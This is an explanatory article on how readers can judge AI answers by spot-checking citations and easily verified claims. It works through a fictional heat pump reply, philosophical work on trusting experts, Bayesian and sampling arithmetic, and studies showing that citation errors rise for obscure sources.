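# Spot-checking citations and easily verified claims to judge AI answers

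## Why readers check part of an AI answer to judge the whole

Spot-checking an AI answer means checking a small part of it and using the result to judge the rest. Readers do this because they can't check everything. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of factual statements in an unfamiliar field, and a reader who could verify them all would seldom have needed to ask. So the reader opens a link or two, looks up a date or redoes a sum, and trusts the rest accordingly. The habit is much older than AI. Auditors sample invoices, and teachers look up one footnote in an essay. Whether it works depends on how the checkable claims relate to the rest.

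Suppose the owner of an old house asks a chatbot whether to replace a worn-out gas boiler with a heat pump, which warms a house by drawing heat from the air outside. The owner says the house needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year. The reply below is fictional, including its figures and four sources.

> Yes, a heat pump should cost you less than a new gas boiler over fifteen years. The national grant scheme opened in 2022 and pays 5,000 towards the installation, according to the energy agency's website. In a field trial of 700 homes, published in a building-science journal, heat pumps delivered three units of heat for every unit of electricity. Yours should perform as well, so it would use 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Your current radiators are large enough. A new boiler would last only about fifteen years, according to a guide from the heat pump makers' trade association,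 and a consultancy forecasts that electricity will become cheaper relative to gas over that period.

The reply contains ten subclaims, or statements that can each be true or false on their own. Some are much harder for a lay reader to check than others.

| Subclaim | For a lay reader | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| The grant scheme opened in 2022 | Cheap | A look at the agency's website |
| The grant pays 5,000 | Cheap | The same page |
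| The trial covered 700 homes | Cheap | The summary at the top of the paper |
| 12,000 divided by 3 is 4,000 | Cheap | Division |
| Heat pumps delivered three units of heat per unit of electricity | Costly | Reading how and when the researchers measured |
| A new boiler lasts about fifteen years | Costly | Replacement records, or a guide from somebody who does not sell heat pumps |
| The present radiators are large enough | Costly | A heating engineer's survey, room by room |
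| This house would do as well as the trial homes | Uncheckable | Expert judgement now, or a winter's meter readings later |
| Electricity will become cheaper relative to gas | Uncheckable | Fifteen years |
| A heat pump will cost less overall | Uncheckable | Most of the above |

The last row is the central claim, on which the advice depends. A reader without expertise can check four of the ten subclaims in a minute or two, but the advice mostly doesn't depend on them. It would be the same if the scheme had opened in 2021, for example. The grant is the exception, because a quick check of it settles a good part of the bill. By contrast, if the radiators are too small, the pump has to heat its water to a higher temperature, its efficiency drops, and the 4,000 might become 5,000 or more.

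Checking the grant can help the owner correct the answer or judge the rest of it. If the agency's website gives 3,000 instead of 5,000, the owner can add 2,000 to the cost, and that correction is useful whether or not the other nine subclaims are right. If the 5,000 is correct, the owner may become more confident about the radiators. That inference assumes that whatever made the checked statement right also affected the unchecked ones. This is sometimes plausible, since a system that misreads a web page may well misread a trial too. But correct division is no reason to trust the radiator advice more, because the system gets the division right for reasons unrelated to radiators. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same two-minute check serves both.

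### Three questions about a citation

A citation raises three separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement attached to it, and whether that statement is true.

The owner can check the field trial by searching for the paper's title, which takes under a minute. If no such paper turns up anywhere, the reply contains a fabricated reference, which is a reference to a work that does not exist. If the paper does turn up, the owner still has to open it and find the passage. The trial may have measured something else, in which case the reply contains an unsupported citation, a real source that does not contain what the answer attributes to it. Partial support is harder to judge. For example, the paper might report three units of heat for well-insulated homes and noticeably less for old ones, and the reply might have left out the condition that matters most to this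 owner.

A claim can be false even if the cited source exists and supports it. The trade association's guide may well give fifteen years as the life of a boiler, but the association has an obvious interest in understating the life of a rival product. A claim can also be true even though its reference is fabricated, as when an answer gives the correct year, 2022, but invents the source for it. A reader who clicks a link, sees a page with a fitting title and returns to the answer has confirmed only that the page exists.

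### How a language model comes to cite

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, using patterns it learned in training from an enormous body of text. The model can produce a citation in three ways, and a reader learns something different from checking the citation in each case.

An AI model can cite from memory, producing the reference the way it produces any other text. It fills in a likely author, title and journal without looking the work up. The result sometimes matches a real paper, sometimes blends several, and sometimes matches none.

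An AI model can cite documents that the system finds by searching before or while the model writes. The system gives these documents to the model, which links to them in its answer. The sources nearly always exist, so a reader learns very little from finding that a link works and more from checking whether the source supports the claim.

The system can also attach a source after the model has written a sentence, by running a separate search for a document that matches it. The source exists and may support the sentence, but the sentence did not come from it. One answer can mix all these methods, and the reader usually can't see which one produced a given link.

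A language model's recall of facts can also be less reliable than a few test questions suggest. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports a test of 16 models on 3,000 factual questions about 600 Wikipedia topics. Each model was asked every question twice, once alone and once in a longer request with four others on the same topic. Almost all the models were more accurate when the question was asked alone. In the paper's example, the correct answer is 264 to 241 BCE, but the long answer gives 264 to 241 AD, an error that a reader could catch with an encyclopedia. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most got only 30 to 50% of the facts right, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the much larger systems that people use in 2026. Still,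 readers who test a chatbot with a few short questions they know the answers to may overestimate the accuracy of its long answers.

### Novices, experts and tests

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one self-proclaimed expert over another. The novice has no opinions in the expert's field, or too little confidence in them to use them. John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. A reader who spot-checks an AI answer is trying to get some reasons of this second kind with little effort. Whether a chatbot counts as an expert is open to argument, though 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) reports that Goldman later counted algorithms such as Google's search engine as experts.

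Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them, either at once or later. The heat pump reply divides in much the same way, since the owner can check the claim about the grant more easily than the one about the radiators. Goldman expects a large share of an expert's premises to be esoteric, and he adds that the novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. An owner who somehow verified the claims about the trial and the radiators would still need to know whether they support the advice.

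Goldman considers five sources of evidence that a novice could use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, evidence of bias, and track records. He is wary of performance in argument, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The same warning applies to chatbots, whose prose is smooth whether or not their facts are right. He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but scoring an expert's past answers would seem to require the knowledge that the novice lacks.

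His solution is that a statement is esoteric only relative to a position, and positions change. In 2000, it took an astronomer to say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly makes such statements while they are esoteric, and repeatedly turns out to be right, must have some way of knowing that the novice lacks. Luck is a poor explanation, because many of these questions have innumerable possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines.

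A spot check is weaker evidence than a track record. The year 2022 and the sum of 5,000 were already on a public website when the chatbot replied, and the owner checked them on that same website. Getting them right is evidence that the system copies public facts accurately. That is useful, particularly if the rest of the answer is copied too, but it doesn't show that the system can predict, as the eclipse forecaster did. The claim most like a forecast is the 4,000 kilowatt-hours, which the owner can check against the electricity meter only after a year, when the boiler is already gone.

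People can also judge a source by whether it agrees with others they trust. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1993), as summarised by Goldman, describes how scientists decide which colleagues to credit. In direct calibration, scientists compare a colleague's statements with their own views. In indirect calibration, they rely on the views of others whom they have already calibrated directly. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), extends the indirect method to laypeople. He cannot judge particle physics, but he can see that nuclear reactors work, which gives him reason to trust nuclear engineers, who rely on physicists. Opening a citation is similar, because the owner trusts the journal on other grounds and finds that the reply agrees with it. But Nguyen extends trust only to people the engineers depend on, and the radiator advice has no connection with the journal.

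Nguyen's chains all end in what he calls an inexpert-available test, a result that an outsider can read, such as whether the mechanic's car starts or the axe hits the target. Some tests are harder to read than others. Checking an accountant's work, for example, may take a little algebra. Nguyen calls a field obvious when the average adult can read its tests, and subtle otherwise. He writes that a good proof in number theory looks the same to his untrained eye as mechanically generated garbage. A subtle field with no links to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts, and he suggests morality and aesthetics as likely cases. Heating is not an island, because anyone can tell whether a house is warm, though the test comes late. An answer about how to weigh a dying parent's wishes against a doctor's advice may contain checkable dates and laws even though no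 outside test exists for its central claim.

He also corrects Goldman by pointing out that a forecast of rain can't yet be verified when somebody makes it, but that doesn't make it esoteric. The same is true of the forecast about electricity prices, and the consultancy's own economists can't check it any better than the owner can.

In this literature, one of Nguyen's worked cases comes closest to the spot-checker's inference. A man knows that he has a blind spot about racial sensitivity. He has found his friend Jed's moral judgement sound wherever he can assess it, so he trusts Jed inside the blind spot as well. Nguyen defends this inference and says it presumes that the different parts of morality are not isolated from one another. Jed plausibly uses one sensibility in all of them. It is less obvious that reading a grant page and sizing radiators draw on one ability, and the case for judging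 an answer by its easily checked claims depends on how much the abilities involved overlap.

In a companion paper, *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), Nguyen admits to using litmus tests, which he treats as narrower than tests of skill. He will discredit a person or group on a whole range of topics because of a single belief, such as support for therapy meant to change sexual orientation. Passing such a test only means that someone has not been ruled out. Many readers treat a fabricated reference as the same kind of failure and throw out the entire answer. Nguyen thinks specialisation forces everyone to use such shortcuts, and he warns that closed communities exploit the habit to discredit outsiders regardless of what those outsiders know.

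The same paper contains a caution about sources attached after writing. Someone convinced of the Paleo diet might choose a circle of trusted peers because they share that conviction. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence than it seems, even if each of them reached the view independently, because the selection guaranteed it. A search for documents that match a finished sentence selects in the same way, and among enough web pages it can often find one that agrees with a false sentence.

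### Gell-Mann amnesia

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and infer nothing from the part they checked. The novelist Michael Crichton described people who find a newspaper story on a subject they know well to be full of errors, then trust the foreign news as much as before. He called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. Crichton thought people were less forgiving elsewhere, and cited the courtroom maxim that a witness false in one thing is false in everything. Jim Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* applies the idea to chatbot users who find several errors in one answer, then open a new chat and trust the next answer.

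Crichton gave no data for his observation, and forgetting an error on one page when reading the next is not always foolish. Different reporters write a newspaper's science and foreign pages, so an error on one may be weak evidence of errors on the other. Two answers from the same chatbot usually come from the same model, so trusting the second after finding an error in the first is harder to defend. Still, a search that found nothing useful for one question may find the right page for the next.

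## How much a passed or failed check should change a reader's estimate

A reader can react too little to errors, as Crichton's newspaper reader does, or may react too much by discarding a whole answer over one wrong date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the estimate should change. The calculation requires rough estimates of how common reliable answers are and how often reliable and unreliable answers pass the check.

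Suppose that every answer is either careful or careless. Writing P(careful | pass) for the probability that an answer is careful given that it passed a check, Bayes' rule is

> P(careful | pass) = P(careful) × P(pass | careful) ÷ P(pass)

The same equation holds with "careless" in place of "careful". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(pass), and what remains is the rule in its odds form:

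> odds of careful to careless after the check = odds before the check × P(pass | careful) ÷ P(pass | careless)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the answer is careful than if it is careless. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the answer is careful, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain the idea with a new pregnancy test. Its makers try it on many women, and the ratio for a positive result is the share of pregnant women who test positive divided by the share of other women who do.

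### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has such trial data for the particular answer being checked. Each claim is right 98% of the time in a careful answer and 80% of the time in a careless one, and 70% of answers are careful. The reader therefore starts with odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, that the answer is careful. A claim that passes has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or 1.225, which raises the odds to 2.86 and the probability to 74%. A claim that fails has a ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1, which lowers the odds to 0.23 and the probability to 19%.

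| Result of checking | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the answer is careful | Expected accuracy of an unchecked claim | Chance that four unchecked claims are all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | – | 70% | 92.6% | 77% |
| One pass | 1.23 | 74% | 93.3% | 79% |
| Three passes | 1.84 | 81% | 94.6% | 83% |
| One failure | 0.10 | 19% | 83.4% | 51% |
| Three passes and one failure | 0.18 | 30% | 85.4% | 56% |

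The expected accuracy is an average over the two kinds of answer. Before any check it is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80%, or 92.6%. Three passes raise it by only two percentage points, and even if a reader were certain the answer was careful, it would be no higher than 98%. The last column matters more for advice like the heat pump reply, whose central claim depends on several uncheckable things all being true. One failure lowers the chance that they all are from about three in four to about one in two.

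### When a failure says more than a pass

In this example, it takes twelve passes to outweigh one failure. Even careless answers pass four checks in five, so a pass is only weak evidence that an answer is careful. But a check is ten times as likely to fail in a careless answer as in a careful one.

The asymmetry follows from a general rule. Before checking, the average of the estimates a reader might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the current estimate. A reader who expected the check to raise the estimate on average should have raised it already. Here, a pass has a 92.6% chance and adds 4 points to the probability of "careful", while a failure has a 7.4% chance and removes 51. Weighted by those chances, the two changes cancel out. The rarer result therefore always moves the estimate further, and if most answers pass, the rarer result is failure.

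For checks that most answers fail, the reverse holds, and a pass changes the estimate more than a failure does. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot, with search switched off, for the exact wording and page number of a sentence in an obscure book, and that careful answers get this right 40% of the time and careless ones 5%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of "careful" from 70% to 95%, while a failure lowers it only to 60%. Goldman's eclipse forecast is impressive for the same reason, since hardly anyone gets it right by luck. But almost every answer, careful or not, gets a calculation such as 12,000 divided by 3 right, so a pass there barely changes the estimate.

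Readers also make mistakes when they check, such as landing on an outdated page or misreading a table. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a computer simulation of people reading a mixture of human and AI text, assumes that a user who stops to verify something judges it correctly only 80% of the time. If that assumption is right, a careful answer appears to fail 21% of checks and a careless one 32%, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.66 instead of 0.1. A failed check then lowers the probability that the answer is careful from 70% to 61%, instead of to 19%. A reader who finds an apparent error should therefore look at it again before drawing conclusions about the rest of the answer.

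### The checked and unchecked claims must share a cause of error

All of these figures are based on the assumption that one property of the answer, its carefulness, affects every claim in it. Without some shared cause like this, a reader would learn nothing about the unchecked claims by checking the others.

To see this, suppose instead that every answer has the same accuracy, 92.6%, and that errors strike claims independently, like rolls of a die. The chance that two given claims are both right is 0.926 × 0.926, or 85.7%. To get the chance that one is right given that the other has passed, divide 85.7% by 92.6%, which gives 92.6% again. A hundred passes would leave it there, and so would a hundred failures. (A reader who didn't know the 92.6% would still learn something from them, but about the chatbot in general and not about this answer.)

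With a mixture of careful and careless answers, the chance that both claims are right is 0.7 × 0.98² + 0.3 × 0.80², or 86.4%. Dividing by 92.6% gives 93.3%, the figure in the table for one pass. The gain comes entirely from the variation between answers. If m is the average accuracy and V is the variance of accuracy from one answer to another, then the expected accuracy of an unchecked claim is

> after a pass: m + V ÷ m
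>
> after a failure: m − V ÷ (1 − m)

In the example V is 0.0068, so a pass raises the estimate by 0.7 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 9.2. The formulas hold for any spread of accuracies, not only for two kinds of answer. If V is zero, neither result changes the estimate. If m is high, a failure lowers the estimate much more than a pass raises it, because the formula for a failure divides by 1 − m.

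A shared cause may also affect only some of the claims, as with the grant and the radiators. If the same kind of carefulness affects both, a wrong grant figure should lower the expected accuracy of the radiator claim from 92.6% to 83.4%. If the two have nothing in common, it should stay at 92.6%. A reader who thinks these two cases are equally likely should lower it to 88.0%, the average of the two figures.

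Several things could damage many claims in one answer: a poor page returned by the search, a topic thinly covered in the model's training text, or simply a weak model. How strongly errors cluster has to be measured. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), a paper on the truthfulness of language models, treats a model's belief about a fact as either structured or unstructured and sets out the odds that it is structured when the model also gets neighbouring facts right. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the exact probabilities, but if this picture is right, a reader should learn more from checking a neighbouring fact than a distant one. Zerhoudi draws a coarser boundary, giving simulated users a separate trust score for each combination of subject and type of author. When they catch an error in an AI answer about medicine, their trust in AI answers about finance does not change.

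How much a check should change a reader's estimate, and even in which direction, depends on what produces the errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models an unreliable text as one with a fixed number of false claims, for instance 2 in 40. A reader who checks five claims at random will miss both errors 76% of the time, so if reliable texts always pass, the likelihood ratio of passing is 1.31. If the text is twice as long but still has two errors, the reader misses both 88% of the time and the ratio falls to 1.14, so a pass is weaker evidence of reliability. Now suppose that every 40-claim text contained exactly two errors. Finding one would lower the expected error rate among the other 39 claims from 5% to 2.6%. Real answers don't contain a fixed number of errors, but a reader who thinks an answer "has had its mistake now" is assuming something close to that.

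### Reliable sources and randomizers

Philosophers studied this problem for witnesses and scientific instruments before it arose for chatbots. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models a source as either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one is a randomizer that gives a positive report with some fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The observer doesn't know which type the source is, and each report changes the observer's estimates of both how likely the hypothesis is and how likely the source is to be reliable.

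One of their examples starts with a 50% probability that the hypothesis is true, a 50% probability that the source is reliable, and *a* set to one half. The instrument tests a consequence that holds 75% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 25% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 62.5%.

They then consider calibration, which is close to a spot check. An archaeologist who has a date from a technique of uncertain quality tries the technique on artefacts with their dates chiselled into them. With the numbers above, each correct date doubles the odds that the technique is reliable, so two correct dates raise that probability from 50% to 80%. The probability of the hypothesis then rises from 62.5% to 70%. Even a perfect technique could not raise it above 75%, because the consequence is only partial evidence for the hypothesis.

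For calibration, Bovens and Hartmann require the known cases to be "roughly of the same nature" as the unknown one. They must also be independent of it and of one another, as when the artefacts come from different sites and differ in style. The year a grant scheme opened is certainly independent of the size of the owner's radiators, but the two claims hardly seem alike in nature.

In this model, a reliable source never errs, so a single wrong date proves that the technique is a randomizer. That standard is too harsh for a chatbot. The earlier example avoids the problem by letting both careful and careless answers contain mistakes.

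The parameter *a* matters most when an unreliable source tends to say yes. If *a* is 0.9, a correct positive report multiplies the odds of reliability by only 1.11, and further positive reports can make the hypothesis less probable. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true has two consequences, each with a 30% probability if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis to 51.3%. A positive report on the other lowers it to 50.6%, because two improbable yeses suggest that the source says yes whatever the truth is. The probability that the source is reliable has then dropped from 20% to 1.5%. Every statement in the heat pump reply favours the heat pump. If the chatbot would have written much the same about any house, the agreement among its statements is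 very weak evidence.

Several independent witnesses who tell the same unlikely story can earn more belief than witnesses who agree on something ordinary, because they are unlikely to have made the same false report by chance. The chapter *Testimony*, in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), deals with reports that are too odd not to be true. The witnesses must be independent, so five web pages that copied one press release count as one witness.

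### Trusting whoever agrees

A spot check judges a source by comparing its claims with known results. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this kind of judgment outcome-based. It contrasts this with belief-based updating, in which people judge a source by how well its statements fit what they already think. For example, a listener who hears someone say that the Earth is flat finds a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker much less reliable.

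In Erik Olsson's model, a source's reliability can take any value from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), rather than being one of two types, and the observer spreads probability over the whole range. Each statement moves the observer's belief in proportion to the average reliability, and moves the estimate of reliability up or down in proportion to how probable the statement seemed beforehand.

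Suppose the owner of the old house is 90% sure that heat pumps stop working in freezing weather, which is false, and thinks two chatbots are each 67% reliable on average. Chatbot A correctly says that heat pumps work below freezing. The owner's belief in this rises from 10% to 18%, but their estimate of A's reliability falls to 55%. Chatbot B confirms the owner's mistake, and their estimate of B's reliability rises to 74%. The owner will now prefer B's answers about radiators too, without having checked any claim from either chatbot.

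The result gets worse if A gives the same correct answer two more times. The second time, the owner's belief in the answer rises to 21%, but trust in A falls to 47%. In the model, a source trusted less than 50% is more likely to be wrong than right, so hearing the correct answer a third time lowers the owner's belief in it to 19%. This is partly an artefact of updating on one answer at a time. An owner who weighed all three answers together from the original starting point would reach 31% belief, but trust in A would still end at 49%, well below where it began.

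The same procedure would favour the right chatbot if the reader started from a true belief. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test whether it helps on average, comparing it with assuming a fixed level of trust. According to von Sydow and colleagues' summary, each simulated observer received ten pieces of evidence and began with an average trust of 0.66. Observers who revised their trust ended up about as accurate as those who never did, and slightly less accurate when the source was good. Neither group learned to recognise a source that was usually wrong. Observers who knew beforehand how often such hypotheses are true did somewhat better by revising their trust, though their errors stayed high in many conditions.

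In the 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues, groups of 30 to 90 observers either exchanged opinions or worked alone, with no motive except accuracy. A group counted as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure of the claim and another was more than 99.9% sure of its opposite. Observers with fixed trust who worked alone never polarised. Those who updated their trust sometimes did, even when working alone, and communication made polarisation more common. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a similar result of repeated learning from testimony, where the learner ends up finding credible only those judgements of sources that support the evidence they have already accepted.

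People seem to reason roughly this way. Von Sydow and colleagues cite experiments by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, as evidence. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in a source and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

Doubting a source because of what it says is not always a mistake. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message that asks for money. The recipient worries about the sender if it comes from a family member, but suspects a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, because acquaintances so rarely ask. An implausible sentence in an AI answer is likewise a good reason to look something up. Lowering the chatbot's score without checking is a problem, though, since the sentence may seem implausible only because the reader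 is wrong.

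## Which claims to check, and how many

A reader with five minutes can check perhaps three or four easily verified subclaims, so it matters which ones they pick.

### Kinds of cheap subclaim

Names and dates are the obvious claims to check, since a reader can look them up in an encyclopedia or on the website of the organisation concerned. The main risk is looking up the wrong thing. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, point out that English Wikipedia had articles on eight Colorado Rivers in September 2025, so a correct length for the Argentine river can look wrong to a reader who checks the American one. Reference works also contain mistakes. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles when Wikipedia gave 156.

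A reader can check the arithmetic within an answer without an outside source, for example by adding up the parts of a total or comparing a person's stated age with the dates of birth and death. If the numbers disagree, at least one is wrong, though the reader can't yet tell which. Numbers that agree can still be wrong. In the heat pump reply, 12,000 divided by 3 is 4,000 whether or not the trial found three units of heat per unit of electricity.

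Verbatim quotations are easy to check because a search engine can look for an exact phrase. The reader can search for six or eight consecutive words in quotation marks, or open the cited page and use the browser's find function. A match is good evidence that the words exist, since eight consecutive words rarely match by chance, but the surrounding sentences may reverse their meaning. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the source may be a translation or a book that no search engine has indexed.

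Checking a citation takes more than clicking its link. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a court declaration with a fictitious citation that linked to a real article. Anthropic, the AI company that had filed the declaration, said a manual check of the citations had missed the error. To catch this kind of error, the reader has to compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the citation.

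If there is no link, the reader can search for the title. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built software that automates this search. It looks in an index of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar, then on the open web, and accepts a reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar. In a long title, that allows for a difference of a word or two. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers failed this test, compared with 50.3% of the references that language models had generated. But no index is complete. Over about a month, 16 people checked by hand 2,530 references in published papers that the software had flagged as unmatched, and found only 739 to be invalid. A reader who can't find a reference should try a second index before calling it fabricated.

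The easiest subclaims to check are those about facts the reader already knows. Someone who grew up in a town can judge a paragraph about its history without looking anything up. But these checks are only as reliable as the reader's own knowledge, as with the owner who was wrong about heat pumps in freezing weather.

### What a clean random sample can rule out

Suppose that a share p of the claims in a long answer is wrong, and that the reader picks n claims at random and checks them without making mistakes. The chance that all n turn out to be right is

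> (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five checks, the bound is 45%, meaning that an answer with 45% of its claims wrong would still pass five random checks one time in twenty. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p. For thirty checks, this approximation gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. For five, it gives 60%, well above the exact 45%.

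| Random checks, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound on the error rate | Rule of thumb, 3/n | Chance of missing all 14 invented references among 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | 77% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 44% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | under 0.01% |

The bound is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the sample, and the actual rate may be far lower. The bound alone doesn't establish a 95% probability that the error rate is below it, because that would require a starting estimate, like the 70% share of careful answers in the earlier example.

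The last column uses the numbers from a real court filing, which had 60 references, 14 of them invented. If a reader picks references at random, the first has a 46/60 chance of being genuine. If it is, the second has a 45/59 chance, and if that one is also genuine, the third has a 44/58 chance. Multiplying the three fractions gives a 44% chance that all three are genuine and the reader misses the problem. Five checks would miss it 25% of the time, and ten would miss it 5% of the time.

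These figures assume the reader recognises every invented reference they check. If the reader catches only 80% of them, the accuracy Zerhoudi assumes for human checks, three checks find none of the 14 about 53% of the time.

Random checks are much better at detecting widespread errors than at finding a single error. If only one of the 60 references were invented, ten random checks would miss it five times out of six. If a reader checks five of the 60 at random and all are genuine, they still can't rule out, at the 95% level, that as many as 26 of the others are invented.

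The inference from the grant to the radiators works only if the same kind of carelessness would have damaged both claims. Choosing claims at random doesn't require that assumption. Every claim has the same chance of selection, so the bound holds however the errors arose.

A random sample supports conclusions only about the claims it was drawn from. In the heat pump reply, the owner can check four of the ten subclaims. If the owner draws the radiator claim and swaps it for an easier one, the sample is no longer a random sample of the reply. Even if the owner checked all four and found them correct, up to six of the ten could still be wrong.

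### Why the easy claims are not a random sample

Readers check the claims that are quick to verify and rarely choose them at random. A fact is quick to verify when many pages repeat it, and those are also the facts that a language model has seen most often in training.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked for the authors. They scored each answer by the share of names the model had invented or left out, so 0% means a perfect list and 100% means no correct name. For papers with at most two citations, the error was over 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations lowered the odds of error by about a third, after allowing for field, age and number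 of authors.

The researchers also searched Google for about 6,000 papers by title and author. Highly cited papers generally had more hits, after the researchers dropped the highest counts in each group, which often came from short titles that matched unrelated pages. So the models tend to get the authors right for the papers that are easiest for a reader to find. The typical paper is harder to find, and 37% of the 1.92 million papers in the full collection had two citations or fewer.

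Error rates also differ within a single reference. Among author lists in which GPT-4o got at least one name right, it missed the first author in 42% and the tenth in 71%, so a reader who checks only the first author is checking the name most likely to be right.

The models in this test worked from memory and had to name somebody every time, so their error rates are higher than they would be for a chatbot that can search or decline to answer. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found the same pattern in a smaller test of only 100 records. GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word once a paper had more than about 1,000 citations.

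Web search only partly closes the gap. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, for the bibliographic records of 931 papers. They scored nine fields in each record, including the year, journal, page numbers and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier).

| Part of the record | Well-known papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
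|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| Page numbers | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| All nine fields together | 93% | 82% | 65% |

Much of the shortfall came from missing fields. Across all the papers, 10% of the fields were missing and about 3% contained a made-up value or one from another source, so a reader would see fewer false statements than the table might suggest. The first-author row overstates the models' ability because the researchers had put the first author's name in the request. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to be correct, accuracy over all papers dropped from 91% to 80%. Checking a name that was already in the question mostly tests whether the system can copy it.

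The pattern also holds for ordinary prose. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then used software to check each statement against the subject's Wikipedia page. Depending on the category, the page supported 74% to 88% of statements about the most-read subjects and 50% to 63% of those about the least-read. But obscure subjects have thinner pages, which may leave out things that are true. For rivers, the gap shrank from 24 points to 13 when the software could also consult other Wikipedia articles. The researchers then compared the river lengths with Wikidata, which avoids most of that problem. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most-read rivers and 99 km for the least-read, even though the most-read rivers are generally longer.

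### When there is nothing to check against

The missing evidence is a problem for readers as well as researchers. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about a million articles that GPT-5-mini wrote, and an audit of 1,000 of them chosen at random. Wikipedia covered only 567 of the 1,000 subjects. On those, 68.4% of the claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were impossible to verify. A related paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), follows the articles' links outwards to increasingly obscure subjects. The share of claims confirmed as true falls from 94% to 56%, almost entirely because more claims could not be verified, while the share found to be false stays below 2%.

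*LLMPEDIA* interprets this as knowledge that outside sources don't cover, and concludes that the model doesn't make more false statements about obscure subjects. That may be right for some of the claims. But an invented detail about an obscure subject is unlikely to have a page that contradicts it, so errors could easily go unnoticed among the unverifiable claims. The least-cited papers in Zhong and colleagues' test were also obscure, but the researchers knew who wrote them, and the models got nearly all of those names wrong. Unlike those models, GPT-5-mini could choose what to write, so its true error rate probably lies between these extremes.

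A reader who checks only the claims that can be settled will find about 98% of them correct, whether the subject is famous or obscure. The reader can't assume the same rate for the other claims.

### How large the bias can be

Suppose an AI answer makes ten claims about well-known things, each with a 93% chance of being right, and ten about obscure things, each with a 65% chance. These are the overall accuracies measured for the well-known and the recent papers in the table above. The answer's expected accuracy is 79%.

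Five claims drawn at random from the twenty would all be right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for five well-known claims. A reader who checks the easy, well-known claims is therefore more than twice as likely to find no errors in the same answer.

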